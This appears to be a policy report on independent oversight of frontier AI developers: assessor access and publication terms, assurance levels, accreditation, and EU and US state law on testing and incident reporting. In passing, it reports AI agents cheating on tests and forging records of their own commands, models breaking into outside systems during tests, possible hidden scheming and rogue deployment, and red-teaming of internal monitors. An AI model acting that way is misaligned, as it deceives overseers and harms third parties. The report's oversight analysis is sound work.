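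Access to the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so testers who see only the final version would miss it. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports an Apollo experiment on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, up from 40% for an earlier one.

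This shows that such tendencies can change a great deal during training, but not that they later become hidden, which is the most important part of Apollo's argument. Apollo also wants to carry out these assessments itself, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives its argument some support. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose during training, and OpenAI's own analysis found that training had reinforced complex cheating. The investigators therefore had no mandate to examine what may have been the most important cause.

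### Who may edit or withhold findings

The right to publish varies a great deal, even between assessments of the same company. Four examples from 2026 show the range.

| Assessment | Developer's control | Assessor's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose | Full control of the text otherwise |
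| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post | METR disclosed this condition at the top |
| METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI received all 61 pages and could redact sensitive details from a broad public summary | The reviewers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's models | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions |

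In the first case, the companies "had no editorial control", according to METR's announcement, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces. METR went on to publish an unwelcome conclusion, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises: agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

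The second arrangement looks worse, because a company's publicists have no obvious expertise in whether an evaluation is sound. METR (2026) said it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and received sensitive information. OpenAI still approved a post reporting that the model cheated unusually often. This is weak evidence that a right of approval need not suppress bad news, because outsiders would not normally hear about a post that a company had refused to approve.

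The October review of OpenAI's monitoring had the least transparent terms. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had done so in some earlier work. Disclosing redactions lets readers ask why passages are missing. Both organizations said they expected more openness in future.

An opinion column in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, proposes a sensible division of responsibilities. The developer could correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker, and an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to leave out of the public version. The assessor would keep control of its conclusion, and the report would record the reasons for each removal and any serious disagreement. Somebody would still have to appoint and pay the reviewer, so the selection problem would remain on a smaller scale. But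 the reviewer's job would be narrow and would not require knowing whether the findings embarrassed anyone.

### Four levels of assurance

Two assessments can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, one using public documents and the other months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) showing how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions.

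| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than AAL-2 | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |
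| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |

According to the scale, no assessor can currently guarantee that a developer has not deceived it in some important way. An AAL-1 assessor shown false records might have done everything the level requires, and the developer would answer for the deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. The October monitoring review, for example, examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was already expanding it. By the time the public summary appeared three months later, the system could have been better or worse than some of the findings described.

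They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A long wait would make qualified auditors harder to find, because much of the field's expertise comes from the developers. It would also have applied to people such as Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI. Many assessors could probably accept a ban on judging a former employer's work, since they could still examine its competitors.

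### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would become "embedded assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces much of the text that OpenAI and Apollo published. That text differs considerably from one assessor to the next.

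| Assessor | Subject | Access | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, chosen researchers | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | First phase covers one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
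| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, chosen researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internals of models, through Goodfire's own software | Embedded researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

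METR may set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected, which gives it real control over the method but not the subject.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an assessor's. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. The newsletter thezvi says this looks much like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's technical work may be excellent, but a firm that debugs a training run should not also certify the result.

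Apollo's terms allow interviews but limit what it can publish from them. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, for example from the monitor's logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and readers would at least learn from a reported refusal that something was missing. It works less well when the evidence exists only in people's memories, as it may when responders decided by phone to let a test continue.

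UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information that would be technically infeasible to provide, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because Apollo would have to suspect that the data existed before it could complain. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

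### What METR had asked for

In October METR had published its own plan for such work, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which has three parts. The alignment part would analyse a developer's internal incidents and assess whether training may be hiding worse misbehaviour. The control part would assess whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third part would measure how far automation is speeding up the company's research.

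OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive" than the alignment part of METR's proposal, which envisions a broad survey of misalignment. METR had given the Hugging Face attack as an example of an incident to analyse. According to Mother Jones, METR also wanted its experimenters to have, ideally, access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The agreement covers one training run and whatever access the two sides settle on. Still, it includes the training records that the Hugging Face investigation had left out.

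Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an assessor could examine a monitor's logs but would find it much harder to learn why somebody had ignored the logs.

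Another criticism from thezvi is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. All four concern models, tests or monitoring, but several failures in July came from decisions about when to stop and restart tests. An assessor that examined only the model might never ask who approved a restart.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal that several developers signed in September.

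The replies are reasonable for a pilot, and Apollo called its part an ambitious first step. But the agreements still don't match Altman's promise. An ordinary employee can read Slack and ask a colleague a question without first checking a list. OpenAI could have said openly that it had promised too much and explained which kinds of access were unsafe, so that critics could debate those reasons instead of its sincerity.

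### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has used several kinds of assessor at once. METR lists two reviews, published on October 20 and November 5, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also lists a March exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR is also examining the break-ins under a separate agreement. METR therefore has more than one view of the company, although each review covers a particular document or system.

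For another project, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Newmoney reports that Faculty will check Anthropic's safeguards and evaluate how its models behave. Anthropic is paying because it considers the work urgent, but says that common funds or governments should pay in the long run. It is also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits, which may use their own resources.

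Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that assessors should have desks, tools and permissions similar to those of internal review teams, and contracts that let them publish their main findings with sensitive details removed. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks for transparency, protection for assessors from retaliation, and access like that of employees with elevated permissions. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled what assessors should see or how they should publish. When the rules are vague, an assessor that wants further paid work has a reason to be agreeable, so paying Faculty is a larger compromise than Anthropic's openness about it might suggest.

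Neither company has found a way around the basic trade-off. METR charges the developer no fees and can walk away, but it has a limited number of staff and chooses its own subjects. A large consultancy can quickly supply people for whatever needs checking, and its many other customers offset the loss of one. But it also has a commercial interest in being hired again, both by Anthropic and by everyone who watches how it treats Anthropic.

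### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on employees who will explain what the documents leave out. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on confidential information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissal to their contacts with outside assessors. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI rejected the two employees' account and said working with assessors was a central part of its safety work.

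The two versions are partly compatible. If an employee broke a confidentiality rule by telling an assessor something, the dispute would be about whether the rule should have allowed it. Outsiders cannot decide that without knowing what the employees shared, with whom, and what permission they believed they had. All three employees later criticised the November agreements. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly. The three employees know the negotiations from the inside, but they also have a grievance against the company.

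Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni's warning that fear may stop employees from raising problems with outsiders is plausible. A list of approved contacts could reassure the employees on it that they are allowed to talk. But the company that made the fault decides who is on the list, and the person who knows about the fault may not be. Protecting assessors from retaliation, as the Forum's letter asks, would not protect that person. A developer could protect such employees by stating in its employment rules that anyone may report a safety concern to an embedded assessor, who is already bound to keep the company's secrets.

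### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Some disputes about access come from a technical problem. An assessor that tests a model through the developer's servers has to send its questions to the developer, which could train later models on them. The assessor could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the model, which are the developer's most valuable secret.

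In the summer of 2026 AVERI and Google tried a way round this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. They called it a double-blind evaluation. The questions came from an unused part of AILuminate, a set of safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. MINT Research gives the details of the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Google supplies the code that runs the model, and AVERI supplies the code for its test. Each can hide parts that contain trade secrets, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that have no route to the network.
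2. Both sides approve the combined program. Nothing runs until they do.
3. The program starts in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The hardware produces a signed statement of which code is running, so each side can check that it is the approved version.
4. The weights and the questions enter the enclave in encrypted form, and the model answers the questions there.
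5. Only AVERI can decrypt the answers. It grades them and sends Google a confidential report.

The test hides the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The organisers estimate that this protection adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and from people reading each other's code.

The trial fell short of the design in several ways. Adapting all of Google's code proved too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of it would go unchecked. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version. Google's own services also sign and verify the statement about the running code, so an assessor that suspected Google of cheating would still have to trust Google. The model fitted on a single graphics chip, unlike the largest models.

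AVERI took no payment, but neither side published a safety score, so the trial demonstrated the method while the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety. The method also doesn't let an assessor examine training data, staff or past decisions. It would suit a government institute with secret questions about weapons much better than an inquiry into why a company restarted its tests. Only AVERI could read and grade the answers, so it would be very hard for anyone else to find a grading mistake.

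### Checking the assessors

An assessor can fail through incompetence, favouritism or carelessness with secrets. At the moment, assessors mostly check themselves for these failures. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. METR also has a public policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports. In August it disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. It deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but developers and readers have to take its word for the outcome.

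Peer review would help catch mistakes of method. A second assessor could repeat part of the work or regrade a sample of transcripts without seeing the first grades. Such checks matter more when AI agents have done much of the reading, as in the Hugging Face investigation. The second assessor would also need access, which the developer's agreement with the first would have to allow. In a small field, reviewers may go easy on assessors who could later review them.

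Brundage and colleagues would add two institutions. An accreditation programme would certify assessors at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialities. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of how good the audits are. Fathom, a nonprofit, goes further and wants the state to license assessors. California has passed a law to create a register of assessors.

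Liability for a negligent report is harder to design. A developer that loses sales because an assessor wrongly called its model dangerous may have a claim under their contract, but one that receives an undeserved clean report has little reason to complain, and the people its model later harms have no contract with the assessor. If contracts were the only source of liability, assessors would risk more by being too harsh than by being too lenient. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose for assessors who follow established practice would reduce the risk of being sued over a harsh report and still leave careless assessors liable. However, judging carelessness would require agreed practices, which hardly exist yet.

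Desai makes the business case for accreditation. The White House Accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with work of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published criteria and an independent quality review. These are good requirements, and a customer or regulator can use them without understanding how a model works. But her company, Schellman, already sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it business. AVERI also promotes a market it hopes to influence, but its interest is less direct because it refuses developers' money.

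Accreditation could reward large audit firms for what they already do well. Its paperwork would burden small nonprofits most, as do the insurance and references that a demanding contract requires. Assessors' training records and written procedures are also easier to inspect than their ability to notice that a model has cheated. Desai herself says that neither technical testers nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. She also warns that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers.

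An audit can also be properly conducted but too narrow to be useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law is narrow in scope and appears to have changed employers' behaviour very little. A fully accredited firm could carry out such an audit without error and leave job applicants no better off.

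Separate endorsements for specialities would reduce the advantage of size, because a team of five biologists could qualify for biology without learning to audit a company's accounts. A practical examination would help more. The accrediting body could give each candidate a model with a hidden flaw, or a set of records with an incident removed, and see whether the candidate noticed. Large firms would have to hire people who could pass, and small ones could prove their skill without a compliance department. The body would need experts to plant new flaws for every round, and it would probably have to recruit them from the same few organisations it was examining.

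## Legal duties and public commitments on safety testing

Accreditation would show which assessors are competent, but it would not require a developer to test its model or let an outsider examine it. The laws that come closest to requiring either are in the European Union and the US states of California, Illinois and New York. They place the duty on the developer and barely mention the contractors that build and run the tests.

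### The provider's duty in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI model and puts it on the European market. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, in Article 55, have applied since August 2, 2025. They cover models with "systemic risk", a danger that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and harm public health, safety or fundamental rights.

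Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a duty to notify the Commission.

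Article 55 requires an evaluation but does not mention contractors or require the provider's own staff to do the work, so a provider may pay a contractor to build the network and run the attacks. The provider is still responsible for meeting the standard. If the contractor's automated grader does no better than chance, the provider has not met it, regardless of the contract's terms. A bank is in the same position under DORA, though DORA states the rule explicitly.

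It is less clear whether the provider must also contain the test. "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, and a test can measure hacking skill very well on a network with an open route to the internet. Point (b) of the same article is a better basis for requiring containment, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. Testing an unfiltered model is part of developing it, but a single break-in at a small company would hardly count as systemic.

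Article 92 lets the Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a model itself when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may "appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf" and may request access to the model, including its source code. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, which would probably rule out a contractor like Irregular, whose customers are providers. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is useful when the Commission already distrusts a provider, but it does not require an independent tester in every evaluation.

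### What the Code of Practice adds

The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers may choose to sign. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Signatories to the Code commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The Code separates those who oversee the risk, own it, support and monitor the work, and give assurance that the work is sound. In a hacking test, a board committee might oversee the risk while the head of safety owns it. Like the matrix Kim and colleagues use, this scheme has no role for contractors, so it would not show which firm was supposed to check the network.

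The Code also requires qualified evaluation teams with enough time, computing power and access to the model. "Independent external evaluators" must test the model in addition to the provider's own tests. The provider may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. A provider that offers unattractive terms may find that no evaluator accepts them, and the Commission would then have to judge whether the search was sincere.

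### California: a duty the developer writes for itself

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies its main duties to large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks and uses third parties to do so. The company can choose how much of the testing to delegate, provided it describes its approach.

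The developer therefore sets much of its own legal duty. If it promises in its framework that staff will confirm a sandbox is offline before every test with the filters off, skipping that check would break state law, and the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If it promises only "appropriate containment practices", the attorney general would have a much weaker case. The law can expose a company that makes specific promises to more risk than one that makes vague ones.

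Two further California laws, both signed on September 9, 2026, regulate the people who check such promises but don't require anyone to hire them. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without joining a state register. The term covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Irregular's tests measure what a model can do, so they would probably fall outside this definition, but Irregular would have to register before auditing a developer's controls for compliance with SB 53.

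A registered auditor may not evaluate a system that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated", and its team must collectively have the necessary skills. Its report must state what the team did not assess and what access it lacked. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, and anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead of some of these rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

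The other law is SB 813. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency designates as experts in AI risk. The assessed company may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending organizations that are careless with security or show poor judgement. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish safety standards for AI systems, whereas the final law only creates a way to recognise the organizations that assess them.

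The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 because AI auditing has no objective standards yet. According to Citizen Portal, its representative warned that a register without standards "will breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to financial audits, which he said businesses could not work without. The Chamber is right that registration would show little about an auditor's skill. But it would let the state remove an auditor whose work turns out to be careless, and lawmakers can add standards later.

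### Illinois and New York

Illinois will require independent audits every year, while neither California nor New York requires them, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, this duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

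The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The report names the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

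The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed and empowered senior people to make sure that the company, "its employees, and its contractors" follow the rules. A thorough auditor would ask who makes sure that an evaluation contractor has sealed its network. But the Act does not require an answer for individual tests, and the auditor judges compliance mainly against a framework that the developer wrote.

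Under the Act, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so primarily for research, development or evaluation. Giving an unreleased model to a contractor for testing is therefore not deployment, and the developer does not yet have to publish a report on the model. When it does deploy the model, the report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but does not have to name them.

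According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, Illinois can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them. A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk" of serious incidents. That definition covers a developer's safety engineer but may not cover an hourly tester at a contractor, who may be the first to see that something is wrong.

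New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that lawmakers would substantially rewrite it the following year, largely to match California's language. According to the statement of purpose that the New York State Senate published with the rewritten law, safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". Care during development would include care in testing, but a statement of purpose does not usually create a legal duty by itself.

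Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where developers will have to register. The office can charge them fees, write regulations and publish yearly reports on AI risks, while the attorney general enforces the law. The office's regulations could require developers to record who verified a test environment, which neither California nor Illinois explicitly requires.

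### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments but creates no comparable duty, because it is voluntary. A developer that signed it could hire an unqualified assessor without breaking any law.

State law may still give such promises some force. The Illinois Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could use that rule against a developer that falsely announced that outside experts had confirmed the safety of its hacking tests under the Accord. Merely failing to arrange the assessment would be harder to punish.

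Illinois also lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state's emergency management agency designates one. A federal guidance document could qualify, but only if it required independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The Accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

### Would a contractor's failure be reportable?

In July 2026, only the Californian and European reporting duties were in force. The Illinois text shows most clearly how American lawmakers approach the problem, because it closely follows California's definitions. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

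- Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

No injuries have been reported from the break-ins in Irregular's environment, which excludes the first and third events. The second requires a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Fifteen infected machines and several hundred rows of data are far below that threshold, although other parts of the Act's definition could fit. It includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and covers the "development, storage,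 use, or deployment" of a model, so it can apply to a test before release.

A risk of catastrophe materialises only when the catastrophe happens, so the smaller break-in was a near miss that shows the risk exists. A lawyer could argue that an uncontrolled hacking model creates a risk of a billion-dollar attack and that the break-in was harm from that risk, but this stretches the wording too far.

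The fourth event excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A capture-the-flag exercise is designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion would probably not apply if a model lied to its developer during one. Irregular's involvement would not change this, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the test, not on who ran it. But the models in Irregular's environment attacked outsiders, and nobody has accused them of deceiving their developers. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the fourth event, since some of OpenAI's agents forged records of their own commands. A regulator would still have to show that this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

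California almost certainly would not have required a report on the 2026 break-ins either. Whether New York would have depends on how closely its rewritten definitions follow California's, but the stated aim of the rewrite suggests it would not.

The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to data protection. Claude Opus 4.7's download of users' email addresses and chat histories might have qualified if EU data protection law covered the company or its users. The Code also sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

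In the EU, the obstacle is timing, because Article 2(8) excludes testing of a model before it goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". The research model that scanned 9,000 addresses was unreleased. Its provider could argue that the test took place in a simulation and is therefore excluded. The injured company would reply that its database was a real-world condition. The text favours the provider, because the Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a simulated environment to gather reliable data, which describes a deliberate trial and not an accidental escape. The exclusion would not cover a model that was already on the market.

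The deadlines also differ. If the events had been reportable, Anthropic, which had found three incidents by July 24, would have faced these dates:

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and New York | 72 hours | July 27 |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | July 29 |
| California | 15 days | August 8 |

In Illinois and New York, the reporting period starts when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty noted that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred, so an investigation can delay the start of the reporting period as well as lengthen it. In both Illinois and California, a developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The EU's Code sets deadlines ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure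 to 15 days for some other harms.

Whose knowledge starts the deadline matters more than whether the deadline is three days or 15. In Illinois, it starts when the frontier developer, defined as someone who trains a model, learns the facts. A contractor that found an open network would have no duty to report it to the state, and could wait a month to tell the developer without any deadline starting. A court might treat the contractor as the developer's agent and count its knowledge as the developer's, but the reporting rule does not settle this. The contractor and the company whose systems the model entered may still use the reporting channel that Illinois opens to the public.

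Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither SB 53 nor the EU regime requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents too small to report individually. In the 2026 break-ins, four developers could each have decided correctly that their own case fell below the reporting threshold, and no regulator would have learned that one contractor's environment connected the cases.

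### Is a duty on the developer enough?

Putting the legal duty on the developer alone makes enforcement simpler, because a regulator can demand an explanation from the developer without first working out which of several firms left a network open. A developer that faces a penalty can also use its contract to put pressure on the contractor, for example by withholding payment for a run until the contractor proves that the network is sealed.

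This depends on the developer having enough reason to apply the pressure. In Illinois, a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by the large-developer rules. A developer might reasonably put more effort into finishing the test before a release than into avoiding that fine. The same amount would hurt a contractor with 45 employees much more, but the Act does not allow the contractor to be fined for a careless test. Customers may leave the contractor after a scandal, though they may have few alternatives.

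Extending every duty to contractors would create other problems. Small nonprofits would need lawyers to run even harmless written tests, and two companies with the same duty might each rely on the other to perform it. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The law could require contractors that run unfiltered models to tell every affected developer, and a regulator, as soon as they find a serious fault in a shared environment, since only the contractor has that information. Contractors in US drug trials already answer to a regulator for the duties they accept.

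Few governments have begun to choose between these arrangements. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters, so their working paper leaves out the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions they found were binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its results. By default, developers in most of these places therefore assess themselves or choose someone else to do it. Schwab and colleagues note that these governments must regulate models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax", which helps explain why they tend to regulate the businesses that use the models instead.

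### Audits and the number of people who answer

Supporters of mandatory audits see them as a way to stop relying on developers' own accounts. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, also sees benefits in outside assessment, but warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

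An audit adds another party to blame. After a break-in, the developer could cite an auditor's finding that it had "substantially complied" with the law. The auditor could reply that it had checked the framework and never looked at that test, and the contractor could add that neither of them had asked about its network. All three could be telling the truth. This could easily happen with the Illinois audit, because it covers the section of the Act on frameworks and disclosures, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. The auditor examines the developer's written procedure for reporting incidents but does not have to check whether the developer reported everything it should have.

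An audit can keep accountability clear if the auditor answers only for its opinion and the developer still answers for the test. Illinois helps by requiring a description of the method and the lead auditor's signature. California's SB 813 also helps because it treats an audit under its standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer there cannot defend itself simply by producing a favourable report.

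Responsibility is most likely to become unclear when readers mistake a finding that a company followed its own framework for a finding that its tests are safe. Audits would be more useful if the auditor also picked several dangerous tests at random and asked for dated evidence that somebody had checked the network. If the developer could not produce it, the report would name the missing record and the executive responsible. Illinois law does not forbid this, and its rule on controls over contractors gives auditors a good reason to ask.

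### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must test | Delegation | Competence and independence | What to report | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 92 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Allowed by implication; provider stays responsible | Commission's own experts must be independent of providers | Serious incidents, without undue delay | European Commission |
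| EU Code of Practice | Signatory provider | Allowed; outside evaluation comes on top of internal tests | Qualified teams and independent evaluators, with exceptions | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Commission, through the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer, under its own framework | Allowed; framework describes use of third parties | None set for testers | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Attorney general |
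| California SB 813 | Nobody | Not applicable | State sets criteria for designated assessors by 2028 | Designated assessors' methods and funding changes, yearly | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Not applicable | No auditing of one's own work; skilled team; registration from 2029 | Results and limits of each audit, to the client | Government Operations Agency; attorney general on referral |
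| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer, under its own framework | Allowed; yearly audit must be independent | Competent auditor with no financial interest | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; redacted audit report | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer, under its own framework | Allowed | No independent audit | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new oversight office |
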